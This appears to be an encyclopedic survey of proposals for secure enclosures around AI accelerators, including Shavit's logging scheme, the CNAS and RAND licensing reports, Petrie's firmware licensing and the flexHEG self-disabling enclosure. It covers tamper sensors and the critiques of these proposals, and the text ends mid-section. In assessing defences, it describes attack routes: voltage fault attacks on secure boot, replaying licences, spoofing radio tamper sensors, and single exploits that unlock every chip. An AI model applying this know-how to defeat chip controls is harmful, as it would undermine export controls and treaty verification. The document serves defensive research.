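# Secure enclosure designs in proposals for hardware-enabled AI governance

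## What a secure enclosure is and why chip governance needs one

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around one or more chips that reveals tampering or responds to it. Banks have long used small ones to protect the cryptographic keys that secure cash-machine PINs. Since 2023, several proposals for governing artificial intelligence have included enclosures for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. The most familiar are the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centers.

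Developers of the largest AI models need huge numbers of accelerators, which very few companies can make. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that this makes the chips a natural place to check promises about AI development, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Within one country, a regulator could rely on cloud companies to check such a promise. Rival states may not agree on anyone to inspect them that closely, so Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to produce the evidence. Their proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), has two main parts. A guarantee processor, which outsiders can audit, monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows the rules. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned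 their report.

Chip governance needs a secure enclosure because the party bound by a rule usually owns the chip, or at least has it on site. An owner can take a server out of its rack and keep it in a laboratory for a month. A rule written into firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, holds only while the hardware is intact. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that if a computer cannot withstand physical tampering, an attacker can just change the software.

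### What a chip can enforce without an enclosure

An on-chip mechanism is a governance function that the chip's own circuits or firmware carry out. Most proposals base these mechanisms on a few techniques that the computer industry already uses.

Secure boot is the simplest mechanism. When the device starts, it checks the cryptographic signature on its firmware and runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Some devices add rollback protection, which stops the owner from going back to an older signed version.

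Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its own state or software. The signing key sits inside the chip, so anyone who trusts the key can check remotely which firmware is running. Attestation is often paired with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the two work together on NVIDIA's H100 GPU: the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, secure boot verifies the signed firmware, and a TEE on the host computer's main processor checks the GPU's attestation report. A developer could use this process to prove something about a training run to a regulator while keeping the model's weights and training data private. The same paper still lists the technique as needing research and development before it is fit for governance.

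A TEE can help show what a machine ran, but it doesn't stop the owner from running something else. Licence checks are meant to fill that gap. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a signed licence. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which a secure clock or a processor-cycle counter measures the time since the last licence, and the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator once that time exceeds a set limit. Each licence can also specify a minimum firmware version, so an owner who doesn't install firmware containing new rules eventually loses use of the chip.

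These mechanisms all depend on a key, a clock or a comparison inside a device physically held by the party suspected of cheating. Secure boot is well known to be vulnerable to fault attacks, which physically disturb a chip so that it makes an error, such as accepting a bad signature. Attackers of secure boot most often change the supply voltage briefly, though they can also cause faults with lasers and probes. Designers can defend against fault attacks, for example by repeating the check, but not every device has such defences.

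TEEs have this gap by design. Manufacturers often present them as protection even against the machine's owner, which is true if the owner works through software. But *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that commercial TEEs exclude physical attacks from their threat model, so users have to trust both the manufacturer and whoever has access to the machine. The paper is written for blockchain developers, who face this problem because strangers operate the computers they rely on. Some blockchain projects accept only TEEs housed by a cloud provider, which then guards the hardware. This seems sensible for an ordinary cloud customer, since the provider has little reason to take its own servers apart. In chip governance, however, the company or state guarding the chips may also be the one suspected of tampering with them.

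According to Petrie and Aarne, as of April 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing features would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They think TEE-backed software might still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted access. Demand for stronger protection has since spread beyond treaty proposals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting valuable models, calls for accelerators whose protections withstand physical attack. It also calls for shielded racks and entry vestibules that stop one person from following another in, though in this setting the building's owner is helping to defend the hardware.

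### Resisting, revealing and responding to tampering

Tamper-resistant protection makes interference slow and difficult. An everyday example is a cash machine, which is more or less a PC in a safe. Tamper-evident protection leaves signs of interference that a later inspection can find, like the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. Tamper-responsive protection detects interference as it happens and responds immediately, like a shop's ink tag that ruins a coat when a thief forces it off. An accelerator with this protection would erase secret keys or disable the chip.

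Real products mix the three, and the terms are used loosely. *Tamper Resistance*, for example, covers all of them under that one title. A seal is useless unless somebody inspects it. A responsive enclosure can work with nobody present, but its sensors need constant power and a false alarm could permanently disable a working chip. An intermediate option is the physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from the unique physical properties of an object. If that object is the enclosure wall, damage to the wall destroys the key, and the accelerator inside can no longer sign attestations.

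Which kind is enough depends on the attacker. Security researchers call an attacker covert if it will cheat only when it expects not to be detected, and overt if it will break the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne give Volkswagen as an example of a covert attacker. Dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they would wrongly pass emissions tests, and the scheme made sense only while nobody noticed. Against a covert attacker, an enclosure mainly needs to leave evidence of tampering. It need not stop every intrusion, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected.

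An overt adversary does not care about broken seals. A state leaving a treaty can open its servers in front of the inspectors, and a tamper-evident enclosure then warns its rivals but leaves it with working accelerators. Petrie and Aarne therefore want promises about future use to be backed by an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can get around the rules or extract the keys. Because intentions change, a government that cheats covertly this year may cheat openly the next, with the same chips.

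### The hardware inside the barrier

The accelerator chip does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it hold the model's weights during a computation. Both are mounted on a circuit board that connects them to other accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) and the wider network. Traffic is heaviest near the chip. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give rough figures of 3 terabytes a second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (NVIDIA's connection between neighbouring GPUs) and 128 gigabytes a second over the standard PCIe link that leads to the broader network. Where a designer places the enclosure's barrier matters because any data that crosses it can be read or altered unless the hardware encrypts it.

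Their reference machine is NVIDIA's NVL72, which they expected to make up much of the construction then under way. Its trays slide into the rack like drawers. Each compute tray holds two boards, and each board carries two Blackwell GPUs, a CPU and two network cards. The full system has 72 GPUs and usually fills one rack. Separate trays hold nine NVLink switches that connect every GPU to every other. The network cards link the rack to other racks by optical cable. A second network connects it to storage and the internet, and a third lets operators monitor the equipment. Pipes carry liquid to the chips to cool them.

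A secure enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a tray, a whole rack or even an entire data center. Larger enclosures are easier to fit around existing equipment, but a single breach exposes more accelerators, and more parts that may need repair sit behind a barrier that nobody is supposed to open.

### The precedent: enclosed cryptographic coprocessors

Designers of enclosures for chip governance can build on earlier work. According to *Tamper Resistance*, banks concluded in the 1970s that commercial operating systems would never protect customers' PINs from the banks' own insiders, so they moved the secrets into separate devices, now called hardware security modules. The first were metal boxes with switches under the lid that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the box. Maintenance engineers were the hardest attackers to stop, because they had repeated access and the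 guards watching them did not understand the work. Manufacturers responded by setting the core in solid resin and later by wrapping it in a membrane of fine conductors that an intruder would be likely to break.

IBM's 4758, the leading commercial product of the early 2000s, was the first to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Licensed laboratories test products against the standard. There is a large gap between levels 3 and 4, and the chapter describes level 3 devices as often easy for experts to attack. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, level 4 of the current version, FIPS 140-3, extends tamper detection and response to the entire enclosure. It also requires protection against deliberately induced faults and features that keep the module safe outside its normal operating conditions. The module is expected to respond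 to tampering by immediately erasing unprotected secrets.

IBM designed the 4758 to resist "funded organizations", the strongest of three classes of attacker that its engineers had defined in 1991. Anderson and his students worked on the device from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which let a programmer with access to the host computer extract PINs or keys from the module. An excellent enclosure would likewise not protect a flexHEG guarantee processor from flaws in its own code. The 1991 attacker classes are also dated, because anyone can now rent a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire a chip at the scale of nanometres, for about a hundred dollars an hour.

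The modern descendants come close to what chip governance needs. According to IBM's data sheet, the 4770, a coprocessor on a plug-in card, is protected from the time of manufacture, and it destroys its secrets and permanently disables itself when it detects tampering. Each device in the family also combines its enclosure with attestation, storing a key pair and an IBM certificate that let outsiders verify that the module is genuine and untampered.

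*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) cites IBM and a smaller firm, Private Machines, as sellers of devices certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-3. However, *Certificate #4558*, which the US standards institute NIST issued for IBM's 4770, lists the older FIPS 140-2 and a sunset date of 21 September 2026. NIST set that date for moving all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list. FIPS 140-3 made few major technical changes, so the expiry has little bearing on how strong the hardware is.

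Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a metal box with room for a complete server inside, but its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* excludes that server from the certified equipment, and switching the server on permanently invalidates the certificate. The level 4 rating is therefore no evidence that the tamper sensors work properly around a computer that is running and giving off heat, even though the R1 looks like the closest match for an enclosed AI server. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

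Banks also buy these modules because they want the protection, and accelerator owners might not. In that respect, satellite television is a closer parallel. Its operators sent each subscriber a card containing secret keys, and pirates attacked the cards through the 1990s while the industry added one defence after another. The operators could replace a broken design quickly and cheaply, but that will not be possible with a data center full of GPUs.

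Petrie and colleagues list three engineering differences that anyone adapting a coprocessor enclosure to GPUs would have to deal with. The first is heat. The 4770 draws at most 23.44 watts, while NVIDIA's B200 can give off 1,200, about fifty times as much, and all of that heat has to leave through or around the barrier.

GPU connections may also be more numerous or more delicate than those of the IBM 4770. The 4770 has nothing like NVLink, and IBM (2023) lists its connections as a PCIe interface, serial ports, a USB port that the firmware does not use, and a few lines for power, battery and an external sensor.

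The last difference is temperature. Extreme cold can preserve the contents of memory after the power goes off, so good modules treat it as a sign of attack. IBM specifies an operating environment of 5 to 40°C for the 4770 and ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs, because conditions outside its limits can trigger the tamper sensors and permanently disable it. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. GPUs can reach high temperatures in normal use, so an ordinary training run might trigger sensors calibrated for a cool, low-power card.

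## The first reports, 2023 to early 2024: on-chip controls with enclosures as later hardening

The first proposals, from March 2023 to April 2024, described several ways to log, license or limit what an AI accelerator does, mostly using security features that many chips already had. Researchers knew that someone with physical access to the hardware might bypass those features. They usually proposed human inspections to address this, perhaps aided by tamper-evident packaging, and treated stronger enclosures as a possible later addition.

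### Logging training runs for later inspection

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to audit training runs after the fact. (Chinchilla is a large language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has a Verifier, such as a regulator or a rival government, and a Prover, the company or state that trains models and wants to show it has followed the rules. Shavit treats the Prover as a covert adversary that may have considerable skill and money, and even government hackers.

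A large model does not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so developers split its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) among many, and each chip holds a piece that changes at every training step. In Shavit's scheme, firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, copies this piece to the host computer's storage and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

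The Prover keeps the copied weights and its trade secrets, but it has to account for every hash with a training transcript, which contains the run's data, settings and intermediate weights. The two sides then check, without exposing the transcript's contents, whether it would have produced the logged weights. If it would, the Verifier can tell whether the run broke a rule, such as a cap on total computation. Shavit left parts of this as open research, including how to check a transcript without repeating the whole training run. A separate system would track chips from the factory onward, because the logs don't help with accelerators the Verifier doesn't know about.

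If attestation were fully reliable, the chips could report their logs over a network without inspections. Shavit thinks remote reporting might deter most Provers but not the best-resourced ones, because unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its checks on signed firmware. The scheme therefore needs inspectors, who would either visit the data center or examine servers that the Prover ships to a neutral site with the storage removed. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number to show that the Prover hasn't quietly sold it, then reads the hashes and checks the logging mechanism for tampering.

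Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from such an inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This may be too optimistic if the packaging covers only the chip, because a fault attack can briefly disturb the supply voltage without damaging the silicon. The packaging would probably have to cover the surrounding circuit board as well.

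Inspectors would need to check only a random sample, large enough to include at least one chip from any large illegal run. Suppose the Verifier inspects *s* chips every *T* days, and a run also lasts *T* days. Shavit's condition for catching it with probability *p* is then:

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*), where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

Here *H* is the computation the rule allows, *a* is the amount one chip can do in a day, *C* is the number of chips the Prover owns, and *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction *H*/*aTC* is the smallest share of the Prover's chips that could have done *H* computation within the period. The other factor is the chance that a chip in use throughout the period recorded at least one snapshot. A snapshot from before the run reaches *H* doesn't prove a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H*.

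By Shavit's figures, a training run the size of the one for PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, would occupy about 990 H100s for 30 days, or 1% of a stock of 100,000. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would hold evidence of the run, so each inspection would have a 0.94% chance of finding some. The Verifier would have to inspect about 244 chips a month, or nearly 3,000 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the run.

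Larger runs need fewer inspections because they involve more chips. For worldwide monitoring of runs of about 10^25 operations, Shavit assumes ten million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

But 1,000 inspections a year is about four every working day, and each one includes a search for tampering that may be the work of a government's best engineers. An inspector could check seals at that pace, but looking for microscopic changes to a chip would take far longer. The number of inspectors needed therefore depends heavily on tamper-evident packaging, which Shavit mentions only as a supplement.

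The scheme also has problems that no packaging would fix. Firmware can't reliably distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until researchers find a way to tell them apart. Hundreds of thousands of older chips were also already in use, many without the necessary security features.

### Chips that need a licence to run

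Two American reports in January 2024 proposed accelerators that would work only with permission. The immediate aim was to enforce US export controls, which had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers were already evading them.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

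Much of this technology already existed in some form. CNAS noted that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized apps, and that Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But CNAS wanted such features strengthened against physical attack before anyone relied on them in hostile settings.

How much strengthening on-chip controls need depends on who holds the chip. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. Serious tampering is unlikely in a minimally adversarial context. "Adversary" here includes an ordinary company trying to evade a regulation.

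CNAS suggested introducing the protection in steps. Firmware updates would first add an early form of operating licence to chips already bound for places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be tamper-evident devices, which CNAS thought could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, making visits less necessary. These steps roughly match the contexts, with firmware for owners who are unlikely to attack, tamper evidence for those who might cheat covertly, and tamper-proofing for everyone else.

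Starting with on-chip controls and adding enclosures later doesn't suit smuggled chips very well. A smuggler's customer will not admit inspectors, so tamper evidence does little once a chip has disappeared, although inspections of the original buyer could reveal that it is missing. CNAS nevertheless presented export control as an especially promising early use. It argued for starting with firmware only on the grounds that the exports were going ahead anyway and a weak licence would be an additional precaution.

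In its recommendations, CNAS gave enclosures as an example of work that chip companies could leave to others. It described them as physical housings that prevent anyone from modifying a chip without compromising its operation. AI chip makers would have to do most of the research themselves, but academic and commercial hardware security laboratories could develop the housings separately for manufacturers to integrate later. NIST would help by producing technical standards and reference designs.

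An enclosure probably cannot be so separate from the product inside it. Its design depends on the chip's heat output and connections, so an outside laboratory would need the chip designer's cooperation early on. CNAS did recognise that adequate physical security was the main technical challenge, and estimated that leading firms could achieve it in 18 months to four years.

The other January report was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. It discussed technical features that might justify exempting a chip from the export rules, including offline licensing and the "fixed set". A fixed set is a group of accelerators that can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. Training a frontier model requires fast connections among many chips, so a buyer could use a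 fixed set for smaller jobs but could not combine hundreds of sets into a training cluster.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites the RAND paper for the point that the most important attacks to prevent are those that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The RAND paper also suggested comparing several readings of a chip's usage, which would make it harder to falsify the meter that a licence depends on. Fixed sets make attacks harder to scale, because an attacker who defeats the limit on one group has to repeat the work on many others to build a large cluster.

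Neither measure protects against a determined state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a May 2025 follow-up that Kulp and Petrie helped write, still treated tamper protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

There was little to test at the time. According to a *Wired* article excerpted by CNAS (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup, had built a demonstration in November 2023. It used an Intel CPU's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, but did not control the use of an accelerator.

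### Licensing by firmware alone

In April 2024 James Petrie, who later co-wrote the flexHEG reports, estimated that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year if the chips had secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that an attacker could not easily rewrite. NVIDIA's public documentation implied that the H100 had all three.

Each licence in this design is a small file, signed by a regulator, that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowed number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz. Clock cycles are a crude measure, but every AI chip can count them, and the design was meant only to switch chips on or off.

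After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence. The licence's signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The licence must also name this particular chip, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. If these checks pass, the chip records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence. Owners of machines with no internet connection could send their chip numbers to the regulator by email.

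The record of used licences is a weak point. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Petrie preferred eFuses, tiny links inside the chip that the chip can burn but never restore. However, a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one of 100 fuses, weekly licences would use them up in under two years. Longer licences would solve that problem, but a stolen chip would then keep running for longer. A regulator who wanted to stop training in an emergency would also have to wait longer for every chip in the country to stop.

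Petrie's alternative was for the chip to generate a new random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then doesn't need to remember old licences, but the system is more complicated. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences, so Petrie suggested requiring signatures from several regulators. Owners might also stockpile licences, which regulators could discourage by asking for attested proof that owners had used their old ones before issuing more.

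Petrie was clear that the design remained open to physical attack. An attacker might interfere with the meter's signal wires or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie hoped that such attacks would need expensive equipment and would be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. He rated firmware verification and rollback protection as highly important, and tamper evidence or tamper-proofing as of medium importance. Manufacturers could add tamper-evident packaging to later products, and inspectors would check it during unannounced visits.

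It is uncertain whether physical attacks would be so hard to repeat. The first chip usually takes the most work to attack, because the attacker has to find the weak point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later proposal for stronger protection within the chip, acknowledges that the firmware design could be vulnerable to attacks on single points of failure. If one small change to a board disabled the halt mechanism, a workshop could probably learn to make that change at scale.

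### The comparison with digital rights management

Chris Rohlf published a critique of the CNAS and RAND reports in the same month as Petrie's design (Rohlf 2024). He has worked in cybersecurity since 2003 and is a non-resident fellow at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Rohlf compares the reports' proposals to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying the films and games they buy. In both cases, a company puts a lock in a device and then gives the device to the person the lock is supposed to restrain.

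Rohlf expected a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Trusted execution environments have a long record of software vulnerabilities. The iPhone's Secure Enclave has held up well, as CNAS noted, but Rohlf argued that an adversary would spend far more on defeating export controls than anyone spends on breaking into an iPhone. Fixing a flaw would also be difficult once the adversary had the chips. Rohlf concluded that the implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

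The critique's most useful distinction is between attacks that work on every chip and attacks that must be repeated on each one. In simplified form, the cost of unlocking *n* chips is *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the cost of discovering an attack and *c* is the cost of applying it to one chip. A general firmware flaw might be expensive to find, but *c* would be close to zero. If an attacker needs custom equipment to extract a PUF-derived secret from each chip, *c* could be high.

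DRM has another weakness that chip controls do not share, which is that after one person has extracted a film, everyone else can copy it without breaking the DRM themselves. Nobody can copy computing power, so an attacker has to unlock every accelerator it wants to use. However, a software exploit can spread the way a film does, and the comparison with DRM is fair if one exploit unlocks every chip. This makes Petrie's firmware-only design the most exposed of the early proposals. Petrie recognised that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip whose rollback counter still accepts it.

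An enclosure would raise *c*. It could also add the risk of destroying a chip while opening it. An attacker who destroys half the chips it opens needs 20,000 to end up with 10,000 that work. But an enclosure would not address flaws in the firmware inside, as the history of IBM's 4758 shows, so Rohlf's objection still applies to the software in any enclosed design.

Rohlf also argued that licensing offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because adversaries will use the others. This goes too far, since unlicensed chips help an adversary only to the extent that it can get enough of them. Shavit had already treated older, unmonitored hardware as setting a minimum size for the training runs that a Verifier could detect. China's own chip industry is a more serious problem, because a licence requirement on American products cannot cover chips that Chinese companies design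 and make themselves. Rohlf pointed to China's plans for new semiconductor projects as evidence that it was willing to invest heavily.

Supporters can reply that these mechanisms don't have to be nearly perfect. For treaties, this reply rests on deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites a rule from research on covert adversaries that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With Shavit's 90% chance of detection, the penalty has to be only about 1.1 times the gain, whereas a 10% chance would require a penalty more than ten times the gain. This deterrent is weaker for DRM, because people who break it at home rarely face inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise argues for tamper-evident assurance of the kind that the IAEA provides, instead of complete tamper-proofing.

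This works well for a state that wants to remain in a treaty, but not for smuggled chips, whose owners have already broken the law and expect no inspection. For these chips, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the lower goal of reducing the expected number that work, as a supplement to ordinary export controls. That is reasonable as long as attackers have to defeat the chips one at a time, but a single general exploit could bring all of them back into use at once.

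Neither reply covers a government that openly leaves an agreement while keeping its accelerators intact. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) addressed this case by requiring that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

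## The 2024 flexHEG design: one self-disabling enclosure per accelerator

In August 2024, two documents made the enclosure central to chip governance instead of a later addition. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) is a short call to funders and research teams. The longer interim report, by Petrie and colleagues, describes a possible design and assesses whether engineers could build it.

Laws usually work by punishing violations afterwards. The memo argues that this would probably not be enough for AI, because a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless. Its goal is for every major power to be confident that no other could break the agreed rules. This is a higher standard than Shavit's, which only requires that inspections be likely to catch cheaters.

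The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the compliance check without permanently disabling the device. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware, so the check has to run on a general-purpose processor.

The interim report relaxes the first requirement. Ideally, nobody could get around the mechanism even with physical access, but the report also gives a "somewhat easier goal" of making an attack on each device too expensive to be worthwhile. An enclosure that costs a state $100,000 to open would fail the memo's test, but it might meet the interim report's easier goal if the state needed thousands of accelerators.

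The memo divides the hardware into four layers. The first, the guarantee processor, decides whether a computation follows the rules. The second is a set of inputs, including an interlock and a secure clock, that gives the processor the information it needs. The third detects tampering and disables the device, and the fourth is a power source that works when the device is unplugged. The memo rates the individual mechanisms from 2 (roughly, an untested concept) to 6 on a standard scale of technological readiness. The goal was to bring all of them to at least level 7, roughly a working prototype in realistic conditions, and the hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

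### Why each accelerator gets its own enclosure

In the interim report's design, each enclosure contains one accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. According to the report, larger enclosures would probably be faster to develop, but GPUs often fail, and repairs inside a shared enclosure could be very complicated.

Smaller enclosures also make large-scale attacks more laborious. To obtain 10,000 working accelerators, an attacker would have to defeat 10,000 enclosures, but only 139 if each enclosure held a 72-GPU rack.

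The guarantee processor is a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a circuit built into a closed-source accelerator. Separation also disrupts the accelerator's design less and lets manufacturers use the same processor with different accelerators. But it lets anyone who intercepts accelerators before a factory encloses them obtain unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without its own guarantee processor.

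With flexHEG, inspectors might no longer need to enter data centers, but someone would still have to check the factories that make the enclosures and processors. The interim report expects all sides to monitor this supply chain, perhaps through random inspections, so the memo is only partly right to present flexHEG as removing the need for chip registries and human inspections.

### Detecting a breach

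The oldest of the proposed sensors is a conductive mesh. A thin track runs back and forth across the enclosure's walls, and a circuit inside continuously measures its electrical resistance. An object that breaks the track or connects two parts of it changes the resistance. The circuit can also measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge, which depends on their spacing and on nearby objects. It can therefore respond to an intruding object even if the track is intact.

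Meshes vary a lot in quality. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compared two commercial security modules in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM's 4765 used a flexible envelope, made by the materials company GORE and covered in opaque resin, with tracks on four layers. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks were at most 0.3 millimetres apart. The layout differed from device to device, so an attacker could not learn it from one and use it on the next. HP's Atalla module had a single loop of track one millimetre wide, with the same layout in every unit.

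Both modules met level 4 of FIPS 140-2. HP's level 4 version apparently differed from its level 3 version only because it also erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range. Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting the FIPS 140-3 tests to certify flexHEG devices. If coarse meshes can also pass these newer tests, the adapted version would need much stricter tests of the barrier itself.

The interim report also considers sensing by radio, which could protect a larger or more irregular space. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a closed metal case. Radio waves from one antenna reflect off everything in the case before they reach the other, so the received signal is a kind of fingerprint of the interior. The device records a reference signal in a trusted place and then keeps comparing new measurements with it. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues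 (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, write each measurement as a sum:

*H*(*f*, *t*) = *H*_R(*f*) + Δ*H*(*f*, *t*) + Δ*H*_T(*f*, *t*) + *N*

*H*_R is the reference signal at frequency *f*, Δ*H* is ordinary drift from causes such as fans and temperature changes, Δ*H*_T is the effect of tampering, and *N* is random noise. The monitor measures only their sum, *H*, and raises an alarm when the distance between *H* and *H*_R exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be higher than the usual drift and noise to avoid false alarms, so the monitor may miss an intrusion with a smaller effect.

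Staat and colleagues had a robot insert metal needles through holes in the lid of a case. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. A running server was much harder to protect. Over ten days, the system reliably detected a needle 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres, almost halfway through the server's 90-millimetre-high case.

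Petrie and colleagues noted that these tests used only metallic probes. Staat and colleagues argue that a system sensitive enough to detect a thin needle will also detect larger intrusions, such as opening the lid. This argument is reasonable for metal, but glass or plastic tools reflect radio waves more weakly and would need separate tests.

The 2025 follow-up identified other weaknesses. The original system used 7 gigahertz of radio bandwidth, which could conflict with spectrum regulations. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues detected a 0.3-millimetre needle at all 250 positions in a desktop computer when they used the full bandwidth. With 20 megahertz, they missed 77.2% of the insertions even at one of the better frequencies. They also argued that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure, work out what signal the monitor should receive and transmit a false one.

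Their solution was a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Changing the reflectors' settings changes the path of the radio waves. The right settings make a narrow signal more sensitive to tampering, and an attacker who doesn't know the current settings cannot predict the correct response. The team set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation they measured without tampering, which guarantees zero false alarms on those measurements but doesn't predict how often a real device would raise a false alarm.

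False alarms matter far more in a data center than in a laboratory. Staat and colleagues' server test lasted ten days, and a data center with 100,000 enclosures accumulates that much operating time in about nine seconds. Each year, it would lose 100 accelerators if just one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm.

A mesh or radio sensor does not cover every attack, because some can cause faults in the chip without breaching the barrier. Petrie and colleagues would add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. IBM's module also has light sensors that can detect an opening in the envelope. The interim report suggests letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the system at a single point. Each extra trigger could also cause false alarms.

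### Why losing power must count as tampering

The owner controls the sensors' power supply, so if an enclosure did nothing when its power failed, an attacker could open it while the sensors were off. Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could alter the monitor before it restarts. In the interim report's design, a battery takes over when external power stops, and the tamper response begins if the battery also fails.

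The battery can be inside or outside the enclosure. An external battery saves space and is easier to replace. An attacker could reach it more easily, but disconnecting it would only trigger the self-disabling response.

Power loss erases secret keys almost automatically, because the design keeps them in memory that needs power to retain its contents. Permanently disabling the accelerator after a power loss is harder, because that takes energy. One option is to store the energy in capacitors near the parts they have to damage. For a self-destruct mechanism based on reactive material, the memo suggests using a powered circuit to prevent ignition, so that the material ignites when the power fails.

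Either way, each accelerator would need uninterrupted power from when the factory arms its enclosure until the accelerator is scrapped. The memo proposes supplying power during shipment and compares this to refrigerated transport. Banks already do something similar with their security modules, but in much smaller numbers. As Immler and colleagues point out, batteries add bulk, restrict the operating temperature and prevent long storage.

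Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, raise the more basic objection that a battery-powered sensor must use very little power, which makes sensitive measurements difficult. They recommend enclosures based on physically unclonable functions (PUFs), which need no battery. Immler and colleagues built covers of this kind, in which the key comes from tiny variations in the capacitance of the mesh. The device measures these variations again each time it starts.

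A PUF cover would make storage and shipping much easier, but it cannot respond while the power is off. An attacker could destroy the cover and its key and still have an undamaged accelerator. To meet the memo's first requirement, designers would also have to build the accelerator chip so that it cannot work without the key.

### Disabling the accelerator

An accelerator that has lost its keys might still be able to train a new model, so Petrie and colleagues compare two ways for the enclosure to disable the chip as well.

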